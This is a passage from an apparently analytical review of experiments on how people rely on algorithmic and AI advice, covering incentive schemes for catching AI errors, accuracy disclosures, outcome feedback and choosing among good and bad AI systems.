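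The advice that people stopped accepting was mostly good. With the static bonus, acceptance dropped by 44 percentage points where the AI was better and by only 7 where people were better. With the dynamic bonus, the drops were 21 and 9 points, respectively.

Holstein and colleagues report that the dynamic bonus made answers more accurate and the static bonus made them less accurate, both with p < 0.001. These claims are hard to accept because the differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, that gives a t statistic of about 0.5, but the paper reports 5 and 6. Even the largest gain, on the images where people were better, is a quarter of a standard deviation, or a t of about 1.4, and could easily be chance. Acceptance fell by more than a standard deviation under either bonus, which is statistically significant by any reasonable calculation.

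The dynamic bonus also slowed people down, and they reported a somewhat higher mental load. Multiplying the average number of completed images by average accuracy gives roughly 16 correct answers per person in the baseline group, 17 with the static bonus and 15 with the dynamic one. An employer with a fixed number of cases might still prefer the dynamic bonus, but it would not suit one who needs as many correct decisions as possible in an hour.

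Many participants seem to have found that they could earn the bonus by choosing "solve" and then entering the AI's own label. The rate of doing this was 45% with the static bonus, 32% with the dynamic bonus and 17% in the baseline group. Some said they did it for the money. Holstein and colleagues write that this brought no advantage under the dynamic bonus, but on the images that carried a bonus it raised the payment for a right answer from 3p to 9p.

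Some answers matched the AI's without being copied, since a person who works out that a blurred shape is a bear will match an AI that labels it "bear". The baseline group had nothing to gain from copying and still produced some matches. But the static group's speed suggests that much of its work was independent in name only. Its members chose to solve most images themselves and still completed slightly more than the baseline group, at about 11 seconds per image. Holstein and colleagues had set the bonus assuming that solving an image takes 20 seconds, so they probably overpaid for the effort.

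Acceptance is a poor measure of reliance in this experiment. If the matching rates are shares of all decisions, people's final answers agreed with the AI about 68% of the time in the baseline group, 58% with the static bonus and 52% with the dynamic bonus. The static bonus therefore reduced agreement by only about 10 percentage points, although it reduced acceptance by 37.

### Paying people to correct bias

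The second scheme paid people to identify and correct biased algorithmic predictions. Li and Fan tested it in two experiments with real-world data, reported in *Bias in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*. They started from the elaboration likelihood model and asked whether a stronger motive to scrutinise predictions would reduce bias without making decisions less accurate.

In the first study, people given an incentive to reduce bias made less biased decisions than a control group and were about as accurate. The second study compared this incentive with one for accuracy. The bias incentive had a larger advantage among people high in need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking), who responded more strongly and reduced bias more. Li and Fan's abstract doesn't name the data sets, define the measures of bias and accuracy or give the size of any effect, so we can't tell from it whether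 the reduction in bias would matter in practice.

People can reduce an algorithm's bias without losing accuracy even if they can't tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Suppose a lender's algorithm recommends rejecting 40 of 100 applicants from one town and 30 of 100 from another. Of those rejected, 20 from the first town and ten from the second would have repaid the loan. A loan officer who wants to reduce this gap could approve ten of the 40 at random, without examining any applications. On average, five of them would repay and five would not, so the number of right decisions would stay the same, but the gap in mistaken rejections would fall from ten to five.

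An officer who could tell which applicants would repay would approve ten of them, closing the gap and adding ten correct decisions. Accuracy did not change in the first experiment, which looks more like the result of approving applicants at random, but the two strategies cannot be distinguished without knowing how often the predictions were wrong. If only a quarter of the rejections had been mistakes, random approvals would have lowered accuracy, and keeping it level would have required some skill.

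The bias-incentive and accuracy-incentive groups both had money at stake, so payment alone cannot explain a difference between them. However, the reported advantage of the bias incentive varied with need for cognition. This result does not establish how large the advantage was on average or whether there was any among people low in the trait.

### Why keen thinkers might respond more to this incentive

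Surprisingly, people who already enjoy thinking responded more to being paid for it. Research on effort in simpler tasks suggests the opposite. *Cognitive effort investment* (Kührt, Graupner and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Sandra and Otto in which higher pay led people low in need for cognition to put more effort into switching between tasks, but people high in it did not. Sandra and Otto interpret this to mean that money adds little to a strong intrinsic motive.

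Kührt and colleagues examined a broader trait that combines need for cognition with self-control. Their 148 participants did a memory task and an attention task at several levels of difficulty and pay, while the researchers recorded speed, accuracy, brain activity and pupil size. Only some of the measures supported the idea that people high in this trait make an effort whatever the pay.

The two lines of research may be compatible. In a memory task, everybody knows what to do, so pay can change only how hard they try. A reward for finding biased predictions also tells people what to look for. People who like thinking may work hard under either incentive, but the bias incentive directs their effort towards a different kind of error. People who dislike thinking may respond to the money but settle for a simple rule, such as going easier on one group. Telling some participants to look for bias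 without paying them for it would show how much the money contributed.

Ability could also explain the result. Kührt and colleagues note that need for cognition and related traits are associated with higher intelligence test scores and better school grades. People with a high need for cognition may therefore have been better at recognising a biased prediction rather than more motivated to look for one.

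### Better discrimination or only more disagreement

The photograph experiment allows a more direct test, because the AI was right on one set of ten images and wrong on another. The acceptance rates for these two sets give a d′ of about 1.4 for the baseline group, 0.5 with the static bonus and 1.2 with the dynamic one. By this measure, the static bonus made people much worse at telling right advice from wrong. The criterion c rises from 0.1 at baseline to 0.8 with the static bonus and 0.5 with the dynamic one, so both bonuses made people less willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

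The dynamic bonus looks better when judged by people's final answers. On images where the AI was right, people accepted its label less often but gave the right final answer more often. They had seen the label before opening the second screen, so they could form their own view and still use the AI's as a second opinion. They also did better on images where the AI was wrong. These gains are too small to rule out chance, but if they are real, the dynamic bonus led people to use advice more selectively than their acceptance rates suggest.

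Even real gains would not show that people had learned to judge individual labels. Every group saw the AI's confidence, and the baseline group already accepted 73% of the labels where the AI was better and 22% of those where people were better. The dynamic bonus then showed people which images had low confidence. They accepted 10% of the labels on images with a bonus and 45% on the others. People could produce this pattern by simply solving the images that carried a bonus, without considering whether the label fitted the picture.

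Holstein and colleagues at least required a right answer, so with 16 categories, merely disagreeing with the AI earns almost nothing. Yes-or-no decisions lack this protection, because rejecting a wrong recommendation automatically produces the right decision. Ben, the careful checker from the earlier example, caught 12 of 20 wrong recommendations and rejected 8 of 80 right ones. If the only reward is a bonus of 50 cents for each error caught, he earns $6, while someone who rejects all 100 recommendations without reading them earns $10.

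The obvious remedy is to deduct money for rejecting good advice. If the deduction equals the bonus, a checker can expect to gain from rejecting a recommendation only when it is more likely wrong than right. Pay for accuracy already creates the same incentive, but deductions allow a larger stake on each decision for the same total cost. At ten cents per right decision, Ben earned $8.40. Paying only for his net gain of four decisions would allow $2.10 for each, 21 times as much. However, weaker checkers would lose money. Carla caught ten errors but rejected 20 good recommendations, so at the same rate she would owe her employer $21.

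An employer could encourage people to challenge advice by making the bonus for catching an error larger than the deduction for a mistaken rejection. If the bonus is three times the deduction, rejecting advice pays whenever the chance of an error exceeds 25%. This may be sensible where a missed error is far more harmful than a needless objection. However, the larger bonus only lowers the level of suspicion at which people reject advice and doesn't help them recognise errors.

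People who lack that ability may do worse. Camerer and Hogarth's review of financial incentives, as reported in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, found that people with money at stake trust their own judgment over a better formula. A reward for overriding the formula would push them further in that direction.

Kaur and colleagues consider paying participants for being right when the AI is wrong, or for reaching the right answer after first disagreeing with it. They advise against this in a study of how people naturally rely on advice, because it would encourage the behaviour being measured. That objection does not apply to an employer, but an employer should not judge the scheme by the number of rejections, since people can reject advice just to raise the count.

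### Paying for corrections when nobody knows the errors

Researchers know the right answers in an experiment, but an employer who knew which recommendations were wrong would correct them and would not need anyone to check.

The dynamic bonus partly avoids this problem, because the AI's confidence determines which decisions carry a bonus. The employer needs to know the correct answer only later, when deciding whether to pay. Holstein and colleagues suggest that such bonuses might suit medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, because organisations record individual decisions and can often observe the outcome. But the AI's confidence must reliably indicate its errors, because the scheme pays nothing extra for catching a confident mistake, which people who trust the AI are especially likely to miss.

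A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money, and a company cannot see how a rejected candidate would have performed. They could check many mistaken approvals but hardly any mistaken rejections, so a bonus based on observed outcomes would make people look only for mistaken approvals.

Another option is to check a random sample of decisions against trusted answers and base pay on the results. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares such spot checks with peer prediction, which bases people's pay on how their reports relate to those of others, and concludes that peer prediction makes things worse. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) qualifies this, citing evidence that when people already make a reasonable effort, some peer-prediction schemes respond to changes in effort about as well as spot checks of 20% of the tasks. Peer prediction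 has a further problem when people receive algorithmic advice, because colleagues who all see the same recommendation can agree perfectly by copying it.

Spot checks become less effective as the algorithm improves. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, *When better AI makes oversight harder*, more reliable systems can make it harder and more expensive for organisations to motivate people to oversee them. When errors are rare, someone who never checks anything is almost always right, so a random sample will seldom expose them.

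Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on the accuracy of a person's answers and cannot fall below zero, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This holds for flat rates per right answer, random spot checks and more elaborate formulas.

Their solution is to plant errors. The employer makes the AI give wrong recommendations on some tasks with known answers and pays a bonus to anyone who corrects them. People know how often this happens but not on which tasks. The value of checking then depends on the number of planted errors and the size of the bonus, not on how often the AI fails by itself.

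The simple functions that Yin and colleagues use as an illustration can be used to compare the cost of paying for right answers with the cost of paying for corrected errors. Suppose that catching a share e of the errors takes effort that a person values at e²/2 dollars per task, or 12.5 cents for catching half. An employer who pays for right answers must then offer $2.50 for each one to make catching half worthwhile when the AI errs 20% of the time, and $50 when it errs 1% of the time. If the employer instead plants errors in 5% of the tasks, a bonus of $10 for each one corrected is enough. Because the person catches half of the planted errors, the bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per task, however accurate the AI becomes.

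The planted errors must resemble real ones. If they look artificial, people will learn to spot them and ignore the rest. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output slightly or reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected. Past mistakes are more natural, but a company with a very accurate system may have few of them.

The model also assumes that effort only removes errors and never replaces a right recommendation with a wrong one, so it cannot show whether the scheme would lead people to reject good advice. In a yes-or-no task, someone who rejected every recommendation would collect every bonus for a planted error. The employer could prevent this by including tasks with known answers on which the AI is right, and deducting money when someone overrules it. Tasks with known answers would also reveal how often each person over-relies or under-relies on the AI, which is rarely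 clear from the outcomes of ordinary work.

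## Accuracy figures and knowledge of one's own ability

Rewards for catching errors help only people who have some idea of when to doubt an algorithm. An employer can try to help them judge this by stating how often the algorithm is right, such as "85% accurate". But to use that figure, people also need to know how often they would be right without the algorithm, and on which cases.

Suppose that half of someone's cases are easy and half are hard. Alone, this person is right 95% of the time on the easy cases and 55% on the hard ones, while the algorithm is right 85% of the time on both. The sensible response to the figure depends on what the person believes about their own accuracy:

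| Belief about own accuracy | Response to "85% accurate" | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every case | Ignore the algorithm | 75% |
| 75% on every case | Always follow it | 85% |
| 95% on easy cases, 55% on hard ones | Follow it on hard cases only | 90% |

Someone who believes they are right 75% of the time is correct about their average, but still loses five percentage points of accuracy because they don't know which cases they tend to get wrong. It also matters which cases the algorithm gets wrong. If it were right on 99% of easy cases and 71% of hard ones, its average would still be 85%, but following it only on hard cases would now lead to 83% correct decisions, compared with 85% from always following it.

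People often misjudge their own accuracy. Jones and colleagues piloted the two-choice questions for their chatbot experiments on 90 students, who answered 47% correctly but were 64% confident on average. The researchers had deliberately looked for questions that people get wrong, which exaggerates the gap. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject recommendations they should have accepted. It also cites Ma and colleagues, who found that people relied on AI more sensibly when their confidence matched their ability.

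### An algorithm that is right 70% of the time

Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, designed a task in which people were better than the algorithm on some images and worse on others. In one version, 55 students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal. In another, 32 students watched a cloud of 300 moving dots and judged whether some were drifting left or right. Students were nearly always right on easy dot images, where a fifth or a quarter of the dots drifted together, but barely better than chance on hard ones, where only 1 or 2% did.

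The algorithm was right 70% of the time on both. The instructions gave this figure, explained that the other 30% of recommendations would be wrong, and repeated the chance of a correct recommendation before each block that included advice. During training, students learned after every image whether they had been right, but they trained only on easy images. They received no feedback in the main part of the experiment. There, recommendations appeared automatically on half of the images in some blocks and on none in the others.

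Students classified about 90% of the easy images correctly. Following every recommendation would have given them 70%, so they must have overruled at least about two thirds of the wrong ones. On hard images with a recommendation, they were right about 60% of the time. This was 13 percentage points better than without advice for the mammograms and 4 points better for the dots, but they would have reached 70% by always agreeing.

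The gain for the mammograms may be misleading. The algorithm only signalled "cancer", so 70% of the images with a recommendation showed cancer, compared with half of the images in the blocks without advice. A student who answered "cancer" whenever in doubt would have done better on the images with a recommendation even if they ignored the recommendation. Liang and colleagues used only the dots in their later experiments, partly to avoid this kind of bias.

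### Advice on request

In the next experiment, 162 students saw a recommendation only if they pressed a key and waited one second. The instructions now said explicitly that the algorithm was 70% accurate on both easy and hard images. Some students trained only on easy images and others on both kinds. After each block of 80 images, some students saw a summary of their own accuracy on each kind.

In a final experiment, all 65 students trained on both kinds and saw the summary, which now included the algorithm's accuracy. About half also received a hint that they could get 70% of the hard images right by using the algorithm. The table shows how often students asked for a recommendation.

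| | Hard images | Easy images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on easy images only | 30% | 8% |
| Trained on both | 40% | 8% |
| Trained on both, with algorithm's accuracy in summary | 47% | 11% |
| The same, with hint | 56% | 17% |

Students made most of their requests on images where they needed help. In the experiment with 162 students, accuracy on hard images rose from 53% in training to 61%, about half the improvement they could have made by always asking for advice and following it. Accuracy on easy images stayed at about 95%.

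On hard images, students who asked for recommendations agreed with at least 83% of them on average in every group, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. This was heavy over-reliance, but it was sensible because students could not tell which recommendations were wrong and the algorithm was much more accurate than they were.

On easy images, students could recognise a wrong recommendation, and Liang and colleagues report that students agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones. But students were right on only 83% of the easy images they asked for advice on, compared with 95% of those they judged alone. If they accepted nearly all the right recommendations, they overruled only about half of the wrong ones, a smaller share than when recommendations appeared automatically. They may have asked mainly when they had not seen the dots properly. They may also have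 been reluctant to reject advice after waiting for it, a possibility Liang and colleagues had raised before the experiment.

The students were therefore good at deciding when to consult the algorithm, but less good at judging what it told them. The researchers gave everyone the 70% figure, so it is unclear how much it helped. Training on hard images raised requests for advice on those images from 30% to 40%. The summary of students' own accuracy had no overall effect, but among students who had trained only on easy images, it reduced requests from 24% to 15% of all images. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students used it to track their improvement rather than to compare themselves with the algorithm. The hint did not reliably change the number of requests, but students who received it scored above 65% on hard images in more blocks (4.2 of six, compared with 3.3). Liang and colleagues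 conclude that better-informed participants relied on the algorithm more, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the training.

Even students with the hint judged 44% of the hard images alone. Some told the researchers that they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and others may have wanted practice or disliked the wait. Liang and colleagues describe an older experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people showed the same reluctance. Participants looked at three grades on each student's report card and judged whether the student was on the honours roll, with the help of a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Even when the instructions warned that people who tried to beat the rule did much worse, most participants departed from it and scored lower as a result. They departed from the rule more often when they received feedback.

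Students kept consulting the algorithm for dots after it made a few errors. Some asked for advice early on about easy images, where they could see the answer for themselves and so test the algorithm. Those who happened to see many errors still asked for help with hard images later. Liang and colleagues argue that the stated accuracy figure had prepared the students for mistakes, unlike the people in the betting studies who abandoned a model after seeing it err. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that was not shown the figure.

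### Predictions about defendants and borrowers

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) found much less evidence that people know when to rely on an algorithm. They asked 1,156 crowdworkers to estimate the risk that defendants would be rearrested or miss their trial if released, and 732 to estimate the risk that borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 cases on a scale from 0% to 100%. One group worked without help, and five saw a statistical model's estimates in different ways, for example with an explanation or after making their own estimate. Only one group learned the outcome after each case.

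Participants then rated the model's accuracy and their confidence in their own decisions. More confident participants did not do better in any group, and in two of the groups judging loans they did worse. In three groups, participants rated the model as more accurate when it had done worse on the cases they saw, and in the rest their ratings were unrelated to how well it had done.

Green and Chen also tested whether people gave the model more weight when its estimates were better. Of the ten groups that saw the model, five for each kind of decision, only the one that judged loans with explanations did so. Three groups gave better estimates less weight, and the other six showed no reliable difference.

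These tests were hard for the participants. Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant or borrower broke the terms and 0 otherwise. If a defendant's risk really is 30%, an estimate of 30% scores 0.91 when the defendant complies and 0.51 when they don't. The estimate is equally sound in both cases, and nobody could have known beforehand in which case to distrust it. The model's accuracy also differed between participants partly by luck, since everyone saw the same model but a different sample of 40 cases.

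Feedback did not help people judging defendants, whose average score was 0.750 without the model, 0.774 with it, and 0.751 with both the model and feedback. Before receiving any feedback, 43% of participants in that last group gave the same estimate as the model. An average of 26% did so in later cases, because many had moved towards 0% or 100%. They had apparently begun to predict what would happen instead of how likely it was. If the true risk is 30%, answering 0% gives an expected score of 0.70, while answering 30% gives 0.79.

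### Why one group knew when to ask

The students in the dot experiments used the algorithm more sensibly than Green and Chen's participants. Feedback alone cannot explain this difference, and what people could learn from the feedback probably matters more. A student who says "left" and learns that the dots moved right has made an error, and a series of such errors shows that they can't judge hard images. But a crowdworker who estimates a 30% risk and learns that the defendant was rearrested may have made no error.

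The students also had more practice. In the experiment with 162 students, they trained on 80 or 160 images and then judged 480 more, while the crowdworkers judged 40 cases in total. But extra practice helps only if people can tell which cases they judge well. Students could see whether the dots were drifting together, but nothing on a loan application shows that the applicant will be unusually hard to predict.

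The experiments differ in all of these ways at once, so the effect of each difference is uncertain. However, the students in the earliest dot experiment improved on hard images with the algorithm's help, although they had never received feedback on such images. This suggests that much of the improvement came from being able to see which images were hard.

The crowdworkers who made their own estimate for each defendant before seeing the model's scored 0.772 on those initial estimates, compared with 0.750 for people who worked alone. Seeing the model's estimates for earlier cases seems to have improved their judgment of later ones, even though they were not told any outcomes and could not say how accurate they or the model were.

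### A 90% accuracy figure for house prices

People who can't compare an accuracy figure with their own accuracy may still respond to it as a general sign of quality. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 crowdworkers to imagine they owned a house and estimate its value. Some were deciding whether to sell it, which stood for a manager's operating decision. Others would state its value on a business loan application, which stood for a reporting decision, one that outsiders examine.

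After their first estimate, participants saw advice from either an algorithm or an estate agent. Half also read that 90% of the adviser's valuations were accurate, meaning within $5,000 of the sale price. The table shows the average weight of advice.

| | Algorithm, no figure | Algorithm, "90%" | Estate agent, no figure | Estate agent, "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
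| Reporting the value | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The accuracy figure made people rely more on the algorithm when they were deciding whether to sell, but not when they were reporting the value. It increased reliance on the estate agent most when people were reporting the value. Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They reasoned that people who have to justify a decision examine information more critically, so they notice that a 90% accurate adviser is sometimes wrong. They also reasoned that these people forgive such errors less in an algorithm than in a person.

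The results give this explanation only limited support. If the figure had drawn attention to the algorithm's errors, people should have relied on the algorithm less than they did without the figure, but the weight they gave it barely changed. People reporting a value already relied heavily on the algorithm, so their reliance had less room to rise. Aghazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the result but consider it less likely, because the figure made the estate agent, but not the algorithm, seem more credible to people reporting a value. Yet in the selling decision, the figure increased reliance on the algorithm even though they found no reliable effect through credibility there either. The statistical evidence is also weak, because for the algorithm alone, the difference in the figure's effect between the two decisions reached only p = 0.06 in a one-tailed test, which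 counts only differences in the predicted direction.

A simpler explanation is that the accuracy figure matters most to people who would otherwise have relied less on the adviser. In a follow-up experiment, 101 people chose between the same two advisers for a reporting decision. The algorithm was chosen over the estate agent by 54% of those asked to be objective and 37% of those asked to be accurate. The difference was again only borderline significant, but it suggests that an algorithm appeals to people who want a valuation they can defend as unbiased. They may therefore rely on it whether or not they know how accurate it is.

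Participants do not seem to have worked out what the stated accuracy implied. In a pilot study, a stated accuracy of 99% led to no more reliance than 90%, although it implies a tenth as many errors. The advice was always 6% below the participant's own estimate, so someone who valued the house at $300,000 would see advice of $282,000. If the stated accuracy was true, the price was 90% likely to be between $277,000 and $287,000. That is a reason to adopt the advice almost completely, but participants who saw the algorithm's accuracy figure moved only about two thirds of the way towards the advice.

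Participants could not compare the 90% accuracy figure with their own record, because they valued only one house and never learned its price. The experiment also cannot show whether the figure helped them tell good advice from bad. The researchers based the advice on each participant's own guess, so people who guessed badly could receive bad advice, and no one saw both a good and a bad recommendation.

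### Learning from outcomes

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that such experiments may underestimate how well people can use an algorithm. They cite research showing that people handle probabilities much better when they experience them over repeated trials than when they read a description. An accuracy figure is a description of this kind. Outcome feedback, which reveals the right answer after each case, lets people learn both the algorithm's accuracy and their own.

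Berger and colleagues reanalysed 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which had found that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone. Researchers call it synergy when the combination does better than both. The students in the dot experiment with 162 participants achieved synergy. Averaged over easy and hard images, they scored about 73% in training and the algorithm scored 70%, but together they reached 78%.

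Only 10 of the 74 studies gave people outcome feedback during the main task, and the typical study had one session of about 30 trials without practice. The table shows the estimated synergy in standard deviations. A negative value means that the person and the algorithm together did worse than the better of the two alone.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 | −0.17 |
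| Results with AI explanations | 0.30 | −0.31 |

Of these four estimates, only the −0.31 for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. Feedback made a tentative difference across all studies, a stronger one where people also received explanations, and no clear difference where they did not. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes whether to believe them. That would fit the CV-screening experiments, where explanations without feedback did not reduce over-reliance. But the estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 results from a handful of studies.

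As Berger and colleagues acknowledge, none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the comparison is also between studies that differ in many other ways. Experiments that did vary feedback had mixed results. Feedback made people less accurate in Green and Chen's experiment, which is not among the ten studies with feedback in the comparison. In the chatbot experiments of Jones and colleagues, it made people trust a bad adviser less.

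However, people seem to have learned from the chatbot's record how often it was right rather than how to judge its arguments. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues showed some participants only a statement of the supposedly correct answer instead of a conversation. A good record did not increase the influence of the conversations significantly more than it increased the influence of these statements, which contained no reasoning to examine. Reliance also tended to start high and fall when people saw errors, rather than grow as they saw a good adviser get answers right.

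Berger and colleagues add that feedback helps only if it is accurate and prompt and the cases contain clues to the right answer. In three data sets that let them follow people from trial to trial, participants learned to side with a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals to go by. Most studies report only averages across trials, which would hide such learning.

Many decisions do not provide prompt feedback. Green and Chen's participants saw the outcome of a case immediately, but the researchers point out that courts and lenders would not. Staff could instead practise on old cases with known outcomes before they start using the algorithm, and keep a separate score for each type of case.

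## Telling people that a system is poor or can err

Most of the accuracy figures in the last section were favourable, such as 70% for hard dot images and 90% for house valuations. A company or regulator might instead disclose that a system is often wrong, or simply warn that it makes mistakes, hoping that people will accept fewer of its errors. Researchers have tested both kinds of message and found that they had different effects.

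### An adviser that is right one time in five

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked people to spot liars with the help of an AI system. They used transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show of the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person. The real one must answer truthfully, while the other two may lie. In one episode, the three claim to be an army captain who climbs mountains. Asked the height of Mount Whitney, one says 20,000 feet and the others say 14,400 and 14,496. A reader who knows the mountain can rule out the first, so the transcripts contain evidence that can be used to check an AI's guess.

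The 545 American participants each read five transcripts and guessed who the real person was in each. They then saw the guesses of an AI system based on GPT-4 and chose, for each transcript, whether to submit their own guess or the AI's. They earned $3 if their final answer for one randomly chosen transcript was right.

The AI had been right on 56% of a larger set of 132 transcripts. By choosing which five transcripts people read, the researchers created a poor adviser that was right on one, an average adviser that was right on two and a good adviser that was right on three. The poor adviser did worse than picking a contestant at random, which would be right 33% of the time. About half of the participants learned only that an AI had also made guesses. The others also learned how many of the five it had got right.

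| Adviser's accuracy | First guess right | Switched to the AI's guess | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, hidden | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20%, disclosed | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40%, hidden | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40%, disclosed | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60%, hidden | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60%, disclosed | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

Everyone saw the AI's guesses without having to ask for them. People may behave differently when they have to ask. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a study by von Schenk and colleagues in which only a minority chose to use a lie-detection algorithm, but those who did almost always followed it.

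The switching rates count all decisions, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant, so no switch was possible. If the two agreed a third of the time, as they would by chance, participants who didn't know the poor AI's accuracy adopted about a third of the guesses that differed from their own, while those who knew it adopted about a fifth.

Without an accuracy figure, people switched to all three advisers about equally often. They could compare the AI's guesses with the transcripts they had read, but this apparently gave them little idea of how good the adviser was. The good adviser raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, while the poor one lowered it by 4.6 points.

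Telling people an adviser's accuracy reduced switching to the poor and average advisers' answers by 7 to 8 points and made no reliable difference to switching to the good adviser's. Among people who knew that their adviser was poor, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points between first guesses and final answers, which Bhattacharya and colleagues present as a recovery. However, people with the poor adviser got about 25% of their final answers right whether or not they knew its accuracy. The informed group's accuracy fell less because its first guesses, made before it learned anything about the AI, were worse, probably by chance.

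One way to allow for this is to compare each group's actual loss with what it would have lost by following every guess. The uninformed group would have fallen from 30.1% to 20%, and its actual loss was nearly half that drop. The informed group would have fallen from 25.5% to 20%, and its actual loss was less than a tenth of that drop. Disclosure therefore probably protected people, but the evidence is modest. It comes from one set of five transcripts, and the significance tests appear to treat each participant's five decisions as independent.

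With the average adviser, informed people ended up more accurate than uninformed people (44.0% against 37.5%, p = 0.049). They also scored slightly higher than either they or the AI did alone, which may mean that they chose more carefully which guesses to adopt. But their gain of 2.2 points over their first guesses could easily have been due to chance.

The poor AI adviser picked the real person from three contestants only 20% of the time. Someone who knew this could have ruled out its choice and picked at random between the other two. That strategy would have been right 40% of the time on average, compared with 28% for participants' unaided guesses on these transcripts. But the experiment let participants submit only their own first guess or the AI's.

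### What people expected of the AI

An accuracy figure changes behaviour only if it differs from what people already believe. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked the uninformed participants how many of the five guesses they thought the AI had got right. The median answer was three for every adviser. A figure of 20% or 40% would therefore have been below the typical expectation, while 60% would have matched it. This fits how often people switched, which fell at 20% and 40% and hardly changed at 60%. Among uninformed participants, the chance of switching was about four percentage points higher for each additional right guess they expected from the AI.

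Participants answered this question after making their decisions, so they may have adjusted their expectations to justify having followed or ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked another 181 people before showing them the AI's guesses, and paid those who answered correctly. The median answer was again three. But being asked first changed how often people switched to the poor adviser, so just thinking about an AI's accuracy may affect how much people rely on it.

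Expectations of AI probably change as systems improve. People used to more capable systems may now expect better than 60% accuracy. If so, telling them the 60% figure would make them rely on the adviser less, even though it is far more accurate than they are.

People also overestimated their own accuracy. Their average confidence in their first guesses was between 60% and 66%, but only 35% of those guesses were right. Someone who believes they are right 60% of the time would see no advantage in an AI with the same accuracy. Informed participants with the good adviser got 46% right in the end, when they could have reached 60% by submitting all of its guesses. The last section showed the same difficulty with favourable figures.

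### Choosing among good and bad systems

People who learn that one system is poor may be able to use another. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, studied this choice using the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons". When buyers cannot tell good products from defective ones ("lemons"), they will pay only what an average product is worth, which is too little for the sellers of good ones. Those sellers leave, the share of lemons rises and buyers will pay even less.

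The experiment kept prices and sellers fixed and studied only the users. Its 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether skin lesions were malignant, loan applications should be approved and hotel reviews were genuine. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They saw the system's answer only after delegating. A correct decision earned 30 coins, worth 10 pence, and participants learned after every decision whether it was correct. A new set of systems appeared each time, so participants could not find a good one and keep using it.

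Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the participant's group. Participants knew that the number of lemons stayed the same, but not what it was.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others received partial disclosure, which gave each system's accuracy score from a supposed test, either about 65% or at least 90%. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, much as a real system can do well on a benchmark and fail elsewhere. Another group, whose systems included nine lemons, received full disclosure, which added a rating of each system's training data that exposed all the lemons.

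These numbers determine how often a delegated decision should be right:

| Way of choosing a system | 3 lemons in 10 | 6 lemons in 10 | 9 lemons in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any system at random | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| Any system with a high score | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| A system known to be good | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Erlei and colleagues expected, based on earlier studies, that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. A typical participant should therefore have delegated whenever there were three lemons. Delegating made sense with six lemons only when using the scores, and with nine only under full disclosure.

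The accuracy scores had no reliable effect on how often participants delegated. Across the groups with and without scores, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine. They were right to delegate less when there were more lemons, but the drop was too small, given that delegating with nine lemons usually meant a wrong answer.

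People without scores overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and feedback after every decision barely improved their estimates. This may be partly because they learned about the systems only by delegating. Anyone who went back to deciding alone after a bad experience received no further evidence about whether the systems were worth using.

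Partial disclosure nevertheless improved results when lemons were not too common. With three lemons, people who saw accuracy scores made about 1.2 more correct decisions out of ten than people who didn't. With six lemons, they made about 0.8 more. With nine, the gain was about 0.3, which could be due to chance. People who saw the scores delegated just as often as those who didn't, but picked better systems. The scores almost made up for the doubling of lemons from three to six.

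Erlei and colleagues report that people became worse at using the scores as lemons became more common. But the scores also became less useful. The share of lemons among high-scoring systems rose from one in eight in the first case to one in three in the second and three in four in the third. They also report that participants with nine lemons chose lemons 55 percentage points too often. The baseline for that figure cannot be someone who made the best use of the scores, because that person would already have picked a lemon 75% of the time, and another 55 points would exceed 100%. Much of the apparent decline may therefore come from the scores rather than from how people used them.

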